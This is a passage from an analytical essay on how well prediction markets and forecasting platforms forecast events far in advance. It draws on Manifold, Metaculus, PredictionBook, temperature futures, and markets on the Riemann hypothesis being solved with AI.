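Manifold has many play-money markets that last longer. The blog post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares prices three days after each market opened, halfway through, and three days before it settled. On average, the early prices were about 8 percentage points too high, the halfway prices 6, and the late prices 1. In markets that lasted about a year, early prices had almost no skill. Accuracy improved with trading volume, but mostly over the first 1,000 mana, and it stopped improving beyond 10,000.

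These figures are unreliable. The post leaves out markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, but nobody could have known which markets those would be when the early prices formed. It also sorts markets by how long they actually lasted, which makes early prices look too high, as in the example of the minister. After a reader objected, the author tried to redo the analysis, found that Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date when the market settles early, and decided to withdraw the post. Some of the bias probably also comes from 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which settled as YES.

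Metaculus, where forecasters compete without staking money, has somewhat better records. In a set of 798 settled yes-or-no questions, its combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.151 with less than a year to go and about 0.17 with more. This small loss of accuracy mostly reflects greater uncertainty. Forecasts made within a year of the answer were well calibrated, but earlier ones overestimated how often events would happen.

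PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists have recorded forecasts since 2008, has data on even longer horizons. Its scores improve with distance, from 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. But people gave more extreme forecasts on the distant questions, and the scores of perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same answers would also have improved, from 0.138 to 0.118, so the trend doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict.

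PredictionBook's users also expected too much to happen. A correction fitted to half of the data turns a 50% forecast into about 45% if the answer is less than a year away, and into about 32% if it is more than five years away. The correction for distant forecasts is rough, because it rests on a small part of 1,369 forecasts, many of them from the same people. These forecasters had no money locked up, so the error must have another cause. People may find it hard to give a low probability to a plausible story when it has many years left to come true. If traders do this too, it will add to the effect of waiting, since both raise the price of any event with less than an even chance.

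The evidence on real-money prices covers less than two years before settlement. Iowa's market on the 2004 election opened in February 2003, about 20 months before the vote, and its other four opened between five and ten months ahead. Page and Clemen's longest markets ran for less than two years. Forecasts made without money at stake extend the evidence to a little over five years, but no study has tested prices ten or twenty years from settlement.

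### What weather traders expected of the climate

Climate change is a good test of whether political controversy distorts prices, because public disagreement about it is large and temperature readings determine the payouts. Since 2001 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange has sold futures on temperatures at airports in American cities. The summer contracts count cooling degree days, which are the degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, added up over a month. A day averaging 85°F adds 20. Winter contracts count heating degree days, which measure degrees below 65°F instead. Each degree day is worth $20, and the main users are insurers and companies such as energy suppliers that lose money in unusual weather.

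Schlenker and Taylor (2019), in *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, followed these prices in eight cities until 2020. They used prices from about four weeks before each month began, when nobody could yet forecast its weather, so the price reflected what traders considered normal for that month. Traders raised their expectations for each summer month by an average of 2.4 cooling degree days a year and lowered them for each winter month by about one heating degree day a year. Weather stations recorded a rise of about three and a fall of about two. Given how much the weather varies from year to year, these changes were not significantly different from those the traders expected.

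Differences between cities and months matched climate models better than they matched past measurements, so traders seem to have relied on the science rather than just extending recent trends. In 2016, fewer than half of Americans believed that human activity was warming the Earth. Anyone who thought the warming would stop could have sold the summer contracts, but there wasn't enough selling to hold the prices down.

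The one exception was February in the north-east, where prices implied that winters were getting colder. Schlenker and Taylor think traders may have been responding to new research on cold air escaping from the Arctic. But neither the weather stations nor the models showed this cooling, so the traders may have been wrong.

This is encouraging evidence about political bias, but it has little bearing on long horizons. A trader pricing July 2015 temperatures that June only had to know how warm Julys had become. As BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out, she could accept the warming so far and still doubt the more severe forecasts for later in the century. The market also had customers who wanted to insure against losses, which a contract on 2050 would probably lack.

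*Can expert prediction markets forecast climate-related risks?* (2024) covers 24 markets with horizons of 2 to 12 months, on subjects such as British temperatures, Atlantic hurricanes and the Pacific warming pattern El Niño. The organisers invited experts to take part for free and paid them according to their results. An automated market maker kept trading going. The forecasts were consistent with good calibration, though 24 markets are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The study strongly recommends running markets over several years, because there is no other way to know whether the result would hold.

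Public exchanges have done less well. Asterisk reports that climate markets on Kalshi and Polymarket attracted few traders, and that Kalshi's early markets on Covid-19 averaged $8,000 each. One of the Covid-19 markets gave a 3% chance that weekly cases in Germany would exceed a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases exceeded that level.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. The case is useful because the answer came suddenly, after people had traded on the question for some time.

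At one point before the proof, prices on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* implied a 25% chance of any proof, human or AI, by that date. That fell to 14% after a few more people traded. In December 2025, another Manifold market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the chance of an AI writing one by the end of the year at 1%, and no AI did. In June 2026, five months before the proof arrived, a third Manifold market put the chance of AI resolving the question before 2035 at 42%, according to the price aggregator CoinRithm.

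About two years before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus were more optimistic, though about a broader question. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in January 2025, with 182 forecasters. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the six million-dollar problems still open. The question had already closed to new forecasts, so the figure may be older. Forecasters expected AI to take longer to do it alone. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 14 forecasters gave a median date of December 2033. None of these figures dates from five years before the proof.

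The proof doesn't show that 14% was too low. Events with a 14% chance happen about one time in seven, and this problem attracts attention now because somebody solved it. Traders were probably also right to give low prices to many problems that are still open. Even twenty unrelated problems would barely be enough to tell a 14% chance from a 30% one, and the problems that AI might solve are related, since one improvement in AI could settle several of them in a few months.

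Much of the relevant news also came late. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had made progress on a related problem. A trader who read this had some reason to raise her estimate, but no reason to expect a proof within three months.

The prices themselves were unreliable. The market that fell to 14% had about 20 traders. In another, a bet of five mana moved the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem before 2050 from 71% to 68%. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* showed a 68% chance before 2032 and 66% before 2033, though the chance can't be lower for the later deadline, since anything that happens before 2032 also happens before 2033. A trader could have bought NO on 2032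 and YES on 2033 for 98 cents and been sure of getting back at least a dollar, but might have had to wait nearly six years for that 2% profit.

Mathematics also ranked near the bottom in the withdrawn Manifold analysis, with an early skill score of 0.05, compared with 0.20 for climate. Mathematicians may have little idea how close a problem is to being solved until someone solves it.

### Prices compared with other forecasts

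On questions that settle sooner, good panels of forecasters often match or beat market prices. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) found that Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment had almost the same errors as the Bloomberg consensus of economists. But Kalshi's own study found that its errors on inflation were 40% lower than the consensus.

Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket with superforecasters on central bank decisions and found the superforecasters more accurate. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' organisation, so it has an interest in the result. Advisor Perspectives (2026) calculated that someone who bet a dollar on the superforecasters' side at every opportunity would have made $477 on 6,393 bets, or 7.5%. That is a useful margin, but many of the bets were placed on different days about the same meetings, so luck could account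 for more of it than if the bets had been independent.

Hypermind, a play-money exchange that gives its best traders modest cash prizes, has been running since 2014. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.119 over 1,141 markets. Selected markets on Polymarket scored 0.155 and those on Kalshi scored 0.151, after weighting to the same mix of subjects. The questions were different, and the report doesn't separate forecasts made long before settlement from those made near it, so it supports only the conclusion that Hypermind is about as accurate as the other two. Asterisk also found too few shared questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold or Metaculus.

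Organisers can also ask traders for their own estimates. In the experiment behind *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, people betting on geopolitical events had to state how likely they thought an event was before each trade. These estimates, combined using established formulas, were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Using both together was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the prices did not reflect everything the traders knew.

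On a slow question, prices would probably miss more of what traders think, because a trader in the no-trade region neither buys nor sells but can still tell an organiser her view. The experiment asked people for their views only when they traded, so an organiser who wanted to hear from her would also have to ask people who had decided not to trade.
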